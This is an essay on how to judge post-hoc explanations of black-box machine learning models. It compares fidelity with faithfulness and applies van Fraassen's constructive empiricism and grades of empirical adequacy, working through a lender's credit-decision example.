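# Standards for judging post-hoc explanations of black-box models

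## Post-hoc explanations and two ways of judging them

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine learning model's behavior, produced after training by a method separate from the model. Lenders, hospitals and courts use models to score applicants, patients and defendants, and people who receive a bad score often want to know why. The research field that tries to tell them is called explainable AI, or XAI. Its methods vary considerably, and people disagree about what a good explanation has to achieve. Some people accept an explanation if it agrees with what the model does, while others also require it to describe how the model arrives at its outputs.

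Practitioners have no settled way to judge explanations. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and eight had either not tested whether their explanations matched the model or had assumed that they did. They also had a language model classify 617 conference papers on explainability from 2023 and 2024. By its classification, 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation is meant to achieve.

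### What makes a model a black box

A black-box model is one whose outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot see or cannot follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, separates two causes. The model may be proprietary, like COMPAS, a commercial tool that the US justice system uses to predict whether someone will be arrested again after release. Or the model may be a function too complicated for any human to comprehend, as deep neural networks usually are. A court order could force a company to disclose its model, but people still could not follow the model if it was too complicated.

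Páez explains in *Axe the X in XAI* why a full list of a neural network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) would not help much to explain its outputs. In a linear model, the effect of each input is independent of the others, so one can read the effect of income, for example, off a single coefficient. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of nonlinear operations, so the effect of changing one input depends on the values of the others. An engineer who had the weights could in principle recompute any output without knowing how to put the reason for it into words.

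Boge points out in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems* that people also call a model a black box because something about its outcomes, rather than the model itself, is obscure. The concern here is with the model, for example why a lender's software turns an applicant down rather than why people default on loans.

Where the stakes are high, Rudin prefers models simple enough to read directly over black boxes. Rudin argues that for tables of meaningful features, simple models usually predict about as well. A three-rule model that uses only age and past crimes predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a 2026 paper, Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, also prefer readable models where they are feasible, but accept that nobody knows how to build a large language model that way. For such systems, post-hoc methods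 are often the only tools available.

### Surrogates, attributions and counterfactuals

The most direct way to explain a black box is to build a surrogate, a second model that people can read, such as a decision tree or a short list of if-then rules. Páez writes the goal as M(x) ≈ f(x), where f is the black box, M the surrogate and x an input. An analyst collects inputs, records the black box's output for each, and fits the surrogate to those outputs rather than to what happened in the world. A surrogate for a lender's model should therefore reproduce that model's mistakes as well as its correct predictions.

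A surrogate of this kind is global because it covers the whole model. Other methods are local and explain one output at a time. The most popular local methods are feature attributions, which score how much each input feature contributed to a given output. LIME and SHAP are the standard examples. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 24 of the 34 respondents had used feature attributions, in 16 different versions.

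*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a small surrogate model in the neighbourhood of a single input. For a text classifier, LIME creates many variants of a document by deleting words at random, runs each through the black box, and gives each a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original. It then fits a linear formula to the weighted results, with a cap on the number of words the formula may use. LIME picks the readable model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g reproduces the black box f near the input, π defines "near", and Ω penalises complexity. The coefficients of g are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The words that influenced one prediction included "Posting", "Host"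 and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the black box is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no linear formula that tracks it.

SHAP, introduced in Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), takes the difference between a model's output for a particular input and its average output, the base value, and divides it among the input's features. It does this with Shapley values, which cooperative game theory uses to divide a joint payoff among players. One reveals the features one at a time, records how much the expected output changes at each step, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order. Suppose a model outputs 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, and approves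 only people with both high income and low debt. If half of all applicants have high income and half have low debt, independently of each other, the base value is 0.25. For an applicant with both, revealing income first raises the expected output by 0.25, to 0.5, and then revealing debt raises it by 0.5, to 1. In the reverse order, debt adds 0.25 and income adds 0.5. Each feature therefore scores the average of 0.25 and 0.5, which is 0.375, and 0.25 + 0.375 + 0.375 equals the output of 1.

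Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the output; a missing feature must score zero; and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs, its score must not fall. Exact scores take a lot of computation because the number of feature combinations doubles with each new feature. In practice, software estimates the scores, often by assuming that features are independent, which is rarely true of features such as income and debt.

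A counterfactual explanation gives no scores, but names some input values, gives alternatives to them, and states the output that would have followed if everything else had stayed the same. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who earned £30,000 and did not get a loan, but would have got it with an income of £45,000. The ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible. But many can be true of the same decision, and the smallest change is of little use to someone who cannot make it, so Wachter and colleagues suggest that several varied ones will often be more informative. They state that a counterfactual describes how a decision depends on facts about the applicant, not the internal logic of the algorithm. Anyone who can query the model can check a counterfactual by submitting the altered application.

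An analyst can do all of this using only inputs and outputs, although some faster variants of SHAP also use a network's structure. Mechanistic interpretability instead tries to identify the parts and steps inside the network that cause its outputs. Different methods can produce several explanations of the same decision, and these are not always consistent, so someone has to decide which to accept and on what grounds. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) write in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* that explanations are almost never unique.

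### Fidelity and faithfulness

We can judge an explanation by its fidelity, which is how well it matches the model's outputs, and by its faithfulness, which is how well it matches the computation that produced those outputs.

Rudin gives an example of how an explanation can have high fidelity and still be wrong about a model's computation. Most models that predict re-arrest use age and criminal history and do not explicitly use race. In the data Rudin discusses, however, both age and criminal history correlate with race, so a surrogate that predicts arrest from a person's race could copy such a model's outputs fairly well. It would still be wrong about the computation, because the model does not take race as an input. Rudin thinks something like this happened in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model with race as one of its inputs to COMPAS scores and concluded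 that COMPAS depended on race. According to Rudin, it is entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond the correlations with age and criminal history. Outsiders could not check this directly because COMPAS is proprietary.

Inferring faithfulness from fidelity requires assuming that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls this the model assumption, and much of the literature relies on it without stating it. Low fidelity counts against faithfulness, because a surrogate that gives different outputs from the black box cannot be carrying out the same computation. But in the re-arrest case, two models make the same predictions while reasoning differently, so high fidelity alone does not show that the surrogate computes its predictions as the black box does.

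Neither property has much to do with plausibility, Jacovi and Goldberg's term for how convincing an explanation is. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these highlights, because sensible-looking ones would accompany correct answers, but they would learn nothing from them about how the model reached its answers. Users' satisfaction, or even their improved performance, is therefore poor evidence of faithfulness.

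Terminology in this area is inconsistent. Ribeiro and colleagues call LIME "locally faithful", meaning that it reproduces the model's behaviour near the input, which is fidelity in the sense used here. Other writers use "external fidelity" for agreement in outputs and "internal fidelity" for agreement in reasoning.

### The two standards

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen made a similar distinction about science as a whole in *The Scientific Image* (1980). Scientific theories describe many things nobody can observe, and philosophers disagree about what a scientist who accepts such a theory must believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* quotes van Fraassen's definitions of the two main positions. Scientific realists hold that science aims at "a literally true story of what the world is like" and that accepting a theory means believing it is true. Constructive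 empiricism, van Fraassen's own, less demanding position, holds that science aims "to give us theories which are empirically adequate" and that accepting a theory "involves as belief only that it is empirically adequate". Roughly, a theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things and events is true.

A constructive empiricist sets a lower bar for accepting a theory but still reads it literally, so a claim about electrons is either true or false. Accepting the theory does not require deciding which. Van Fraassen also allows people to believe in electrons, since his thesis is about what science aims at, and a scientist may believe more than that aim requires. Acceptance involves a commitment as well as a belief: the scientist commits to keep working within the theory and to approach new phenomena using its concepts.

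Under the realist standard, an explanation of a black-box model is acceptable if it is faithful, meaning true of the model's computation. Faithfulness can be a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead. Under the constructive empiricist standard, an explanation must fit what people can observe of the model, and accepting it requires no belief about the computation behind it. Existing methods already tend toward one standard or the other, though mostly implicitly. Mattioli and colleagues find that the simplest gradient-based methods rest on the assumption that the model contains an explanation for the analyst to find, whereas layer-wise relevance propagation, a related technique, defines the explanation as a set of scores that add up to approximately the model's output.

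In 2025, Müller, Toborek and colleagues explicitly applied van Fraassen's standard to AI in *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*. They proposed treating a trained classifier as an object of scientific study and building a theory of it, from which people could draw explanations as they needed them. The theory was a surrogate that had to agree with all the observations used to build it, predict unseen cases well enough for its user, and be open to revision by an algorithm. They welcomed agreement with the classifier's reasoning, which a realist would have put first, but classed it as a pragmatic virtue, meaning a feature that makes a theory more useful without making it more likely to be true.

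The fuller version appeared in 2026. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, make three demands:

- **Adequacy.** The surrogate must reproduce the black box's output on every available observation. Agreement on 99% of them is a failure.
- **Adaptability.** When a new observation contradicts the surrogate, a procedure laid down in advance must revise it until it fits again.
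- **Auditability.** The documentation must set out the assumptions, design choices and revisions in enough detail for a third party to check them.

Adequacy corresponds to the belief in van Fraassen's account of acceptance, and adaptability corresponds to the commitment. Auditability is less closely related to his account, and Müller and colleagues defend it by pointing out that scientists document their theories and open them to a community's scrutiny. Success on unseen cases is no longer a criterion. The 2026 paper requires no guarantee about behaviour that nobody has observed, which is a weaker demand than van Fraassen's because his covers all actual observable phenomena, recorded or not.

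Rudin's objection that explanations "must be wrong" does not rule out the first demand. Rudin reasons that a surrogate with perfect fidelity would make the black box superfluous, because one could use the surrogate instead. That argument concerns agreement on all possible inputs, but Müller and colleagues require perfect agreement only on a finite record. A surrogate can achieve that while differing from the black box on other inputs.

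### A lender's four decisions

Credit is a useful case for comparing the standards because the law already requires lenders to explain their decisions. Under the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of the lending rules, the reasons a lender gives for a refusal must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A surrogate that matches every decision but relies on the wrong factors would not satisfy this requirement. The interpretation does not require the lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, let alone the whole computation. In Europe, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), reports a ruling in a case where a mobile operator refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was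 entitled to an explanation that made it possible to understand and challenge the decision.

Suppose a lender's model is a black box to everyone outside the firm, and outsiders know of four of its decisions. Income and debt are in thousands of pounds.

| Income | Debt | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 10 | approve |
| 70 | 15 | approve |
| 40 | 10 | reject |
| 30 | 25 | reject |

Rule A is "approve if income exceeds 50". Rule B is "approve if income exceeds 50 and debt is below 20". Both are surrogates that anyone can read, and both give the right decision in all four cases. They differ only for applicants who earn more than 50 and owe 20 or more, and the record contains no such applicants.

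If the lender's model behaves like rule A, the person with an income of 30 and a debt of 25 would need only an income above 50 to get the loan, but if it behaves like rule B, they would also need a debt below 20. The model may also work in a way that resembles neither rule. It could subtract debt from income and approve when the result exceeds 40, which yields the same four decisions. A realist would want to know which of these computations, if any, the model performs. A constructive empiricist would ask only whether a rule fits the model's observable behaviour, and both rules fit the four cases equally well. This leaves open what would justify accepting either rule.

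## Empirical adequacy: which behaviour an explanation must match

Rule A and rule B both match the lender's four known decisions. Whether that is enough to accept either depends on which behaviour an explanation must match: only the decisions on record, those and any that people will see later, everything the lender's software ever does, or everything it could do. Van Fraassen used the term "empirical adequacy" for one of these standards, and Müller and colleagues use it for a much weaker one.

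### Van Fraassen's definition

Van Fraassen treats a theory as a family of models, using "model" in a different sense from machine learning. Hricko explains in *How to understand empirical adequacy as an aim of science* that a theoretical model is one way the world could be according to the theory. One theoretical model of Newtonian mechanics might contain two bodies, the forces between them and the paths they follow, and another might contain nine bodies.

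Van Fraassen calls the parts of a theoretical model that represent observable things empirical substructures. For example, people on Earth can observe only a planet's apparent motion, which in Newton's theory is the difference between the planet's true motion and the Earth's. Those differences, unlike the true motions, are empirical substructures. He uses "appearances" for what experimental and measurement reports describe, such as an astronomer's plot of a planet's position each night. A theory is empirically adequate if it has at least one theoretical model in which all the appearances are isomorphic to empirical substructures. That means every element of the appearances, and every relation between elements, has a counterpart in the model.

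All the behaviour has to fit inside a single theoretical model. Suppose the theory is that the lender's software compares each applicant's income with a stored threshold and approves anyone above it. It has one theoretical model for each possible threshold. The incomes and decisions are the empirical substructure, while the threshold is hidden. Any threshold from 40 to just under 60 fits the four known decisions. If the lender then approved someone who earned 45 and rejected someone who earned 55, each new decision would fit some threshold, but no threshold would fit both, so the theory would not be empirically adequate.

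Van Fraassen's "all" includes phenomena that nobody ever observes. Hricko discusses one of van Fraassen's examples, a colony of bacteria in Antarctica several million years before there were humans. The colony contained a definite number of bacteria at each moment, and a theory of bacterial growth is empirically adequate only if it fits those numbers, though nobody can ever check them.

### Four grades of adequacy

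Philosophers have also described weaker and stronger standards. Given a black box f and a surrogate M, each standard requires that M(x) = f(x) for every input x in some set, and the set grows as the standards get stronger.

Fit to date covers the inputs whose outputs someone has already recorded. Manifest adequacy covers every input whose output anyone has observed or will observe. The term comes from *A Modest Defense of Manifestationalism*, where Asay and Bordner complain that critics have confused it with fit to date. Empirical adequacy covers every input that the black box ever processes, including those whose outputs nobody observes. Modal adequacy covers every input that the black box could process. According to Hricko, the philosopher Giere discussed modal adequacy in 1985 and Ruyant developed it in a 2021 book. Modal adequacy would require Newton's theory to also fit apparent motions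 that bodies could have had but never did.

Suppose the lender's software subtracts debt from income and approves when the result exceeds 40, and it only ever processes six inputs. Four led to the known decisions. The fifth is an applicant with an income of 80 and a debt of 10, whose approval becomes public. The sixth is an existing customer with an income of 90 and a debt of 30, whom the software scores for a marketing list. It returns "approve", but a fault deletes the result before anyone reads it. The software would also approve someone with an income of 45 and a debt of 2, but no such person ever applies.

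Here is how well four explanations match this history. The lookup table only lists the four known decisions and gives no answer for anyone else.

| Explanation | Fit to date (first four) | Manifest adequacy | Empirical adequacy | Modal adequacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup table | yes | no | no | no |
| Rule B: income above 50 and debt below 20 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Rule A: income above 50 | yes | yes | yes | no |
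| Income minus debt above 40 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Rule A does better than rule B only because of a result that nobody saw. Asay and Bordner would question whether that result should count. Van Fraassen argued that believing a theory true, and not just empirically adequate, adds nothing that observation could ever test. Asay and Bordner point out that the same argument applies to believing a theory empirically adequate, and not just manifestly adequate. By definition, no observation will ever separate two theories that differ only about what nobody will observe. If that is a reason to stop short of truth, it is equally a reason to stop at manifest adequacy. The view that science aims only at manifest adequacy is called manifestationalism, and Asay and Bordner know of nobody who has endorsed it. They do not fully endorse it either, but they think philosophers have dismissed it because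 of one bad argument.

Hricko also prefers manifest adequacy to van Fraassen's standard for a more practical reason. Hricko argues that an ideal is useful if people can do something to approach it, even if they never reach it. They can approach manifest adequacy by predicting what they will observe and checking. But they can do nothing beyond this to bring a theory closer to fitting phenomena that nobody can ever observe. This argument is persuasive for prehistoric bacteria but less so for software, because much of a black box's unobserved behaviour can be observed by querying it. For example, anyone with access to the lender's software could run the lost input again and see the result.

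Even modal adequacy does not satisfy a realist. If incomes run from 0 to 200 and debts from 0 to 100, both in whole thousands, there are 201 × 101 = 20,301 possible applicants. A list of the correct decision for each of them would be modally adequate, but looking up an entry is a different computation from subtracting debt from income.

### What the 2026 standard lets through

Müller and colleagues (2026) require an adequate explanation to fit only the observations made so far. They present this as van Fraassen's own standard, writing that constructive empiricism requires a theory to be consistent with "all available" observations. But in a summary table in the same paper, they give the wider requirement that a theory be consistent with all observable phenomena, and list the narrower one beside it as its translation for AI.

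The demand for adaptability narrows the gap a little, because each version of the surrogate must fit the behaviour recorded so far. But a version that later needed revision was never manifestly adequate. Only the version in place after the last observation is sure to match everything that anyone observed. By then the lender may have retired the software, although the surrogate could still help people who dispute old decisions.

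Fitting the observations to date is a weak requirement, because the lookup table meets it just by reproducing them. The table also has a definite update procedure, in which the maintainer adds a row for each new observation, and an outsider can audit it by comparing the rows with the record. It therefore seems to meet all three of the 2026 demands, but it gives no answer for 20,297 of the 20,301 possible applicants.

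Müller and colleagues could object that they also want surrogates to be compact, which a table with a row for every observation is not. But they class compactness as a pragmatic virtue, so a surrogate that lacks it is inconvenient rather than inadequate. A better objection is that, on their reading of van Fraassen, accepting a theory involves expecting it to apply to future observations, and nobody could expect that of the lookup table. They do not, however, ask anyone to test whether the expectation is reasonable.

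The comparison above counts a missing answer as a failure, in line with Asay and Bordner, who require a theory to capture all the truths about the phenomena it covers. But one could read the lookup table as a theory that these four people get these four decisions and that anything may happen to everyone else. Such a theory has a theoretical model for every way of filling in the gaps. Because the theory rules out almost nothing, one of these models must match what the software does, which makes the theory empirically adequate by van Fraassen's definition. This is presumably why constructive empiricists want more than adequacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as valuing theories that are "empirically adequate and empirically strong", where a strong theory is roughly one that excludes a lot.

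### Dropping the test on unseen cases

In 2025, Müller and colleagues still required a test on unseen cases. The lookup table would have failed that test because it gives no output for any applicant outside its four rows.

This requirement was hard to reconcile with the demand that a surrogate fit every observation. Suppose a user sets aside 1,000 of the lender's decisions as a test and asks for 95% accuracy. A surrogate that gets 960 right passes, but the 40 it gets wrong are observations too, so it does not fit every observation. If the user adds those 40 to the record and revises the surrogate, the score of 960 applies only to the old version.

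Without the test, every decision can go into the record immediately. Nobody has to choose a pass mark, and constructive empiricism gives no basis for choosing one. Anyone who holds the log can determine whether a surrogate fits the decisions to date by running it on every entry. A test score, by contrast, is only an estimate, and it can mislead if later applicants differ from those in the test.

Users lose evidence about the next case. The 2026 paper describes a shift in the grounds for trust, from "one-off predictive performance on unseen data" to guarantees about process. Those guarantees mean that someone will correct an error once it is found, but they do not help a person who receives the wrong explanation before then. Rules A and B both have a perfect record, for instance, but one of them must be wrong about a new applicant with an income of 65 and a debt of 25. Gava (2019), in *A Modest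 Refutation of Manifestationalism*, makes a similar complaint about science. If science aimed only to fit past observations, prediction would be optional, and Gava doubts that anyone would call the results scientific theories.

A strict follower of van Fraassen might reply that the test never provided such evidence. Van Fraassen denies that there is any purely epistemic warrant for going beyond the evidence, and Hricko also doubts that past fit supports conclusions about future fit. On that view, 960 correct answers out of 1,000 are facts only about the past. The position is consistent, but it gives no reason to expect rule A to do better than a coin toss on the next applicant, and few people who use explanations could work with so little.

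The loss seems larger than the gain, and it was avoidable. A maintainer can run the surrogate on each new case, note whether its answer is right, and only then add the case to the record that the surrogate must fit. The 2026 paper already reports something similar, the share of observations that did not force a revision, but only as an optional diagnostic. Making this diagnostic compulsory and setting a minimum score would restore most of the 2025 requirement without holding out any data.

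### Inputs that nobody runs

If nobody runs an input, there is no output for a surrogate to match, whereas the bacteria in Antarctica existed whether or not anyone counted them. Empirical adequacy therefore doesn't require a surrogate to be right about inputs that nobody runs, however much users care about them. For the applicant who earned 30 and owed 25, rules A and B disagree about whether an income of 55 would have been enough. If nobody ever runs that input, either rule could be wrong about it and still be empirically adequate. A user who asks what the model would do wants modal adequacy, at least for inputs close to their own.

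The 2026 framework has this problem too. It uses interfaces, which are procedures for answering users' questions from the record. One example is meant to show how an input's important features would have to change to get a different outcome. It looks for the nearest region of inputs to which the surrogate assigns another label. But Müller and colleagues guarantee that the surrogate matches the black box only at recorded points, and such a region usually contains many points on which nobody has run the black box. The answer may well be right, but the surrogate's match with the recorded points does not ensure that it is.

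Running the altered input turns a possible case into an actual one. An analyst with access to the lender's software could run all 20,301 possible applicants, and fit to date and modal adequacy would then be the same. Larger models have too many possible inputs for this. With 100 yes-or-no features there are 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, or about 10³⁰, and running them all at a billion queries a second would take some 40 trillion years. Outsiders often cannot run any inputs at all.

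It is also unclear whether a constructive empiricist is entitled to talk about what a model would have done. Van Fraassen holds that counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if things had been different, are not in general objectively true or false. James Ladyman argued in 2000 that this undermines constructive empiricism from within. *Constructive Empiricism and Modal Nominalism* (Monton and van Fraassen, 2003) sets out his argument before replying to it. The argument is that calling something observable implies a counterfactual, that we would observe it if it were present to us in suitable conditions. Van Fraassen needs observability to be an objective matter, because empirical adequacy depends on it. But if an objective claim implies a counterfactual, that counterfactual must also be objectively true or false. So van Fraassen must either accept objective facts about mere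 possibilities, which an empiricist would rather avoid, or give up an objective standard of adequacy.

Monton and van Fraassen reply that the truth of a counterfactual depends on what the speaker holds fixed. Asked whether a bomb would have exploded if you had pulled the pin, you might say no, because you would have disarmed it first. But the questioner was probably holding fixed that the bomb was armed. Once the context settles what is held fixed, the answer can follow from ordinary facts, without appeal to other possible worlds. "If you had looked in that drawer you would have seen the letter" is true because the letter is in the drawer and people can see letters. Monton and van Fraassen treat observability the same way. A neighbour of van Fraassen's studied which gun flashes are visible at night. The research concerned actual properties of the flashes, such as their duration and intensity,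 even though a flash can be visible without anyone seeing it.

This reply works well for software. If the applicant's debt and the program stay the same and the computer works normally, the program determines what the software would do with an income of 55. Monton and van Fraassen remark that a classical mathematician takes "computable" to mean that a certain kind of function exists, even though the "-able" suggests possibility. One can similarly treat what a fixed, deterministic program would output as the value of the function it defines. On this view, modal adequacy requires metaphysical assumptions no stranger than those of arithmetic.

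But the reply creates a problem for anyone who wants to judge explanations by behaviour alone. The letter inside the drawer makes the statement about the drawer true, but in the lender's case the truth depends on the program, which outsiders cannot see. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Ladyman made a similar rejoinder in 2004, arguing that for things nobody ever observes, regularities among the actual facts are not enough to settle the matter unless they reflect real laws. Recorded decisions, however many, do not imply what the software would do with an input that nobody has run. A realist will conclude that people who want reliable answers to such questions should try to find out how the program works.

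The encyclopedia describes two other options for a constructive empiricist. Paul Dicken suggested in 2007 that one can accept counterfactuals about observability without believing them, as one accepts the rest of a theory. Van Fraassen himself reads "X is possible" as meaning that X appears in some model of the accepted theory. Neither option is much use to a loan applicant. An applicant who has accepted rule A can say that an income of 55 would have got them the loan, while one who has accepted rule B can say that it would not. But the applicant was asking about the lender's software, and might spend years raising their income because of the answer.

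### Reasons to look for new behaviour

Weak standards also give people little reason to find out more. Rosen (1994), in *What is constructive empiricism?*, makes this objection to manifestationalism with a story about an archaeologist who studies Etruscan urns. Only one patch of ground remains unexplored, and the archaeologist may either dig there or destroy it. The argument goes roughly as follows:

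1. The archaeologist's theory fits every urn that anyone has observed.
2. Digging might turn up an urn that contradicts the theory.
3. If the archaeologist destroys the site, no such urn can come to light, and the theory will fit every urn that anyone ever observes.
4. So if science aims only to fit what people observe, the archaeologist should destroy the site.
5. But a real scientist would dig.
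6. So science does not aim only to fit what people observe.

Van Fraassen's standard requires the theory to fit the buried urns whether or not anyone sees them, so the archaeologist has a reason to dig.

Asay and Bordner offer five replies. First, the theory cannot count as manifestly adequate while there are observations still to come. Second, the archaeologist is in no position to know that it is manifestly adequate. Third, destroying the site only replaces some observations with others, since people will go on observing things as long as they exist. Fourth, science aims to end up with an adequate theory, not to protect the present one, so an archaeologist who finds an awkward urn can adopt a better theory. Their fifth and main reply is that the aim of a practice does not by itself give anyone a reason to act. Knowing the aim of stamp collecting gives nobody a reason to collect stamps,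 and whether the archaeologist digs depends on whether they want to know what is there. Gava responds that theories have intended domains, so observations of other things do not threaten a theory of Etruscan urns, and destroying the site does protect it.

Suppose the lender judges the person who maintains its surrogate only by whether the surrogate agrees with the existing log, and it agrees with all 10,000 entries. Running an unusual application through the software might reveal a disagreement. The maintainer has no reason to run one and, if revising the surrogate takes work, some reason not to.

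Most of Asay and Bordner's replies are weaker here than in the archaeologist's case. The maintainer can know that the surrogate meets the standard, because the standard covers only the log. Gava's point about domains applies, since only this software's behaviour matters. The aim of science may not give any individual a motive, but an employer who judges people by a standard does.

Their point about replacing the theory holds up better. Under the 2026 framework, a disagreement is not a failure as long as the update procedure then restores the fit. If the lender judges the maintainer after the revision, the maintainer therefore loses little by looking for disagreements. New applicants will also keep arriving, and if the software logs every decision automatically, the maintainer cannot exclude their cases. This removes most of the incentive to avoid new observations, but the maintainer still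 has no reason to try inputs unlike those of ordinary applicants.

Adopting van Fraassen's stricter standard would help the archaeologist more than the maintainer. The urns are already in the ground, but an application that nobody runs has no output, so the maintainer can keep it out of what the surrogate must match by not running it. Hricko describes a similar objection to constructive empiricism itself, which Ladyman and Ross raised in 2007 and Ruyant in 2021. The objection is that scientists can make empirical adequacy easier to achieve by not doing an experiment that would create a phenomenon that would not otherwise exist.

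Monton and van Fraassen had answered an earlier version of this objection. They argue that a theory gains empirical strength when it correctly predicts a new phenomenon, that creating a phenomenon is a good way to challenge a competing theory, and that created phenomena rule out hypotheses about natural ones. The third argument applies best to the lender, because a query that nobody would otherwise have made may show that rule A is wrong, and rule A also covers people who will apply anyway. The second is relevant only if someone maintains a rival surrogate, which few lenders would pay for. The first gives a good reason to make new queries, but people want empirical strength in addition to adequacy.

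Hricko embraces that conclusion and argues that science has several aims, none of them primary, including building manifestly adequate theories, making new observations and producing new phenomena. The archaeologist should dig because making new observations is itself an aim, and should then revise the theory if the urns contradict it. Van Fraassen has moved partway towards this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he allowed in 2024 that science may have other aims, such as greater scope. Mohler and Monton (2025) add in *Notes to Constructive Empiricism* that he still puts empirical adequacy first.

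Hricko's pluralism answers Rosen, whose argument requires manifest adequacy to be the only aim or the main one. But it is less satisfying as an explanation of why scientists look for new phenomena. Rosen complained that manifest adequacy could not account for this practice, and Hricko accounts for it by adding the practice to the list of aims. One could defend almost any weak standard this way. Hricko says that scientists want new observations partly to test their theories and partly for their own sake. But people who test a theory on a case that would never otherwise have arisen seem to want it to be right about possible cases as well as actual ones. That is a reason to care about modal adequacy, which Hricko sets aside. Pluralism also does not settle how to divide time or money between the aims when they compete.

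It works better as a rule for the maintainer. The lender could require that the surrogate match the log and, separately, that the maintainer run a set number of inputs each month that differ from those in the log. An outsider could check both, and neglecting the second would no longer make the maintainer's record look better. The questions users ask are a reasonable guide to choosing the inputs. If the lender tells rejected applicants what to change, the maintainer should try those changes on the software. In the example above, two queries would refute both rules. The software rejects an applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 25, whom rule A would approve, and it approves one with an income of 90 and a debt of 30, whom rule B would reject.

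## What counts as an observation of a model

Queries like these add decisions to the record, and so far a surrogate has had to match only decisions. But an analyst can also compute feature attributions, and an engineer with access to a neural network can read its weights and its activations, the numbers its internal units produce for a particular input. The more of these we count as observations, the more an explanation has to fit.

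### Where van Fraassen draws the line

Van Fraassen holds that people observe only what they perceive without instruments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that someone looking into a microscope sees an image, not a cell. He counts the moons of Jupiter as observable because people would see them unaided if they were close enough, but people can't see a cell unaided from any distance. He treats light as unobservable too, and says he could accept that a particle theory of light fits the phenomena while remaining agnostic about whether light exists.

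Van Fraassen leaves it to science to find out what people can observe, because that depends on their bodies. He accepts that the boundary between observable and unobservable is vague, and he doesn't insist on its exact position. In *Expanding the Empirical Realm*, Dellsén calls that position a "free parameter" of constructive empiricism. An empiricist could count whatever reliable, widely available microscopes reveal as observed, as long as the boundary still plausibly separates the empirical from the non-empirical.

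The unaided-senses test gives no reason to treat a model's outputs as observable and its internals as unobservable. People see the word "approve" on a screen only after electronics has turned stored charges into pixels, and weights and activations reach the screen in the same way. Either both outputs and internals are observable or, strictly speaking, only the display is.

One empiricist argument favours activations over attribution scores as observations. The encyclopedia describes the philosopher Kusch's defence of van Fraassen, which points out that naked-eye observation requires only a theory of eyesight, while using a microscope also requires a theory of the instrument. Someone who wants to assume as little as possible therefore has a reason to accept only naked-eye observation. To read an output or an activation, an analyst has to trust the computer's ordinary logging and display. To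 read a LIME score as information about the model, the analyst must also believe that LIME's random sampling and linear formula show which features mattered. Yet Müller and colleagues include LIME scores in their record and leave activations out.

### Is a model's "true reasoning" unobservable?

Something can be hidden without being unobservable. Jupiter's moons, for example, were observable before anyone had seen them. Müller and colleagues argued in 2025 that a black box's "true reasoning" is unobservable because a black box is opaque by definition, but opacity shows only that the reasoning is hidden. A company's secrecy about its weights makes a model harder to observe, as distance did for the moons, but does not make it unobservable.

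Müller and colleagues did not face even that obstacle in their own demonstration. They trained a neural network to sort abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three classes using seven measurements. The network has four hidden layers of 32 units each, which makes 3,523 adjustable numbers if every unit has the usual constant term. For each abalone, the hidden layers produce 128 activations, all of which the researchers could have printed.

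A model's reasoning can be observable even when it is hard to understand, just as an inscription is visible even if nobody can decipher its language. Someone could object that the reasoning is what the numbers in a network amount to, not the numbers themselves. For example, the reasoning might be that the network weighs shell size against body weight. Nobody can see that by reading a list of weights, but this only makes the reasoning hard to understand.

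Some claims about internals are as easy to check as claims about outputs. Anyone with access to the network can take readings to check the claim that "this unit is active whenever the shell is longer than 10 centimetres". "The network chose this class because that unit was active" is a causal claim, and van Fraassen holds that what counts as the cause depends on the interests of the person asking. A constructive empiricist could therefore be agnostic about the causal claim, but has no similar reason to ignore the claim about when the unit is active.

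Better reasons to leave internals out are that outsiders often cannot get them and that a method using only inputs and outputs works for any kind of model. These reasons are practical, and they no longer apply once someone has access to the internals. In their 2026 framework, Müller and colleagues let the designers of a record include any "other observations derivable from the black-box", which clearly covers activations.

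### People with microscopes for eyes

The philosopher Paul Churchland attacked van Fraassen's line in 1985 with a thought experiment about humanoids born with an electron microscope permanently in place over the left eye. They would count viruses among the things they see. A human who looks through an electron microscope is in functionally the same position, but according to van Fraassen does not observe viruses.

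Van Fraassen replied that the answer depends on whether we count the humanoids as part of our epistemic community, the group whose science is under discussion. If we do, viruses become observable for all of us. Otherwise, we should treat the humanoids like instruments. They reliably indicate whatever a human with an electron microscope does, and what is observable for us stays the same.

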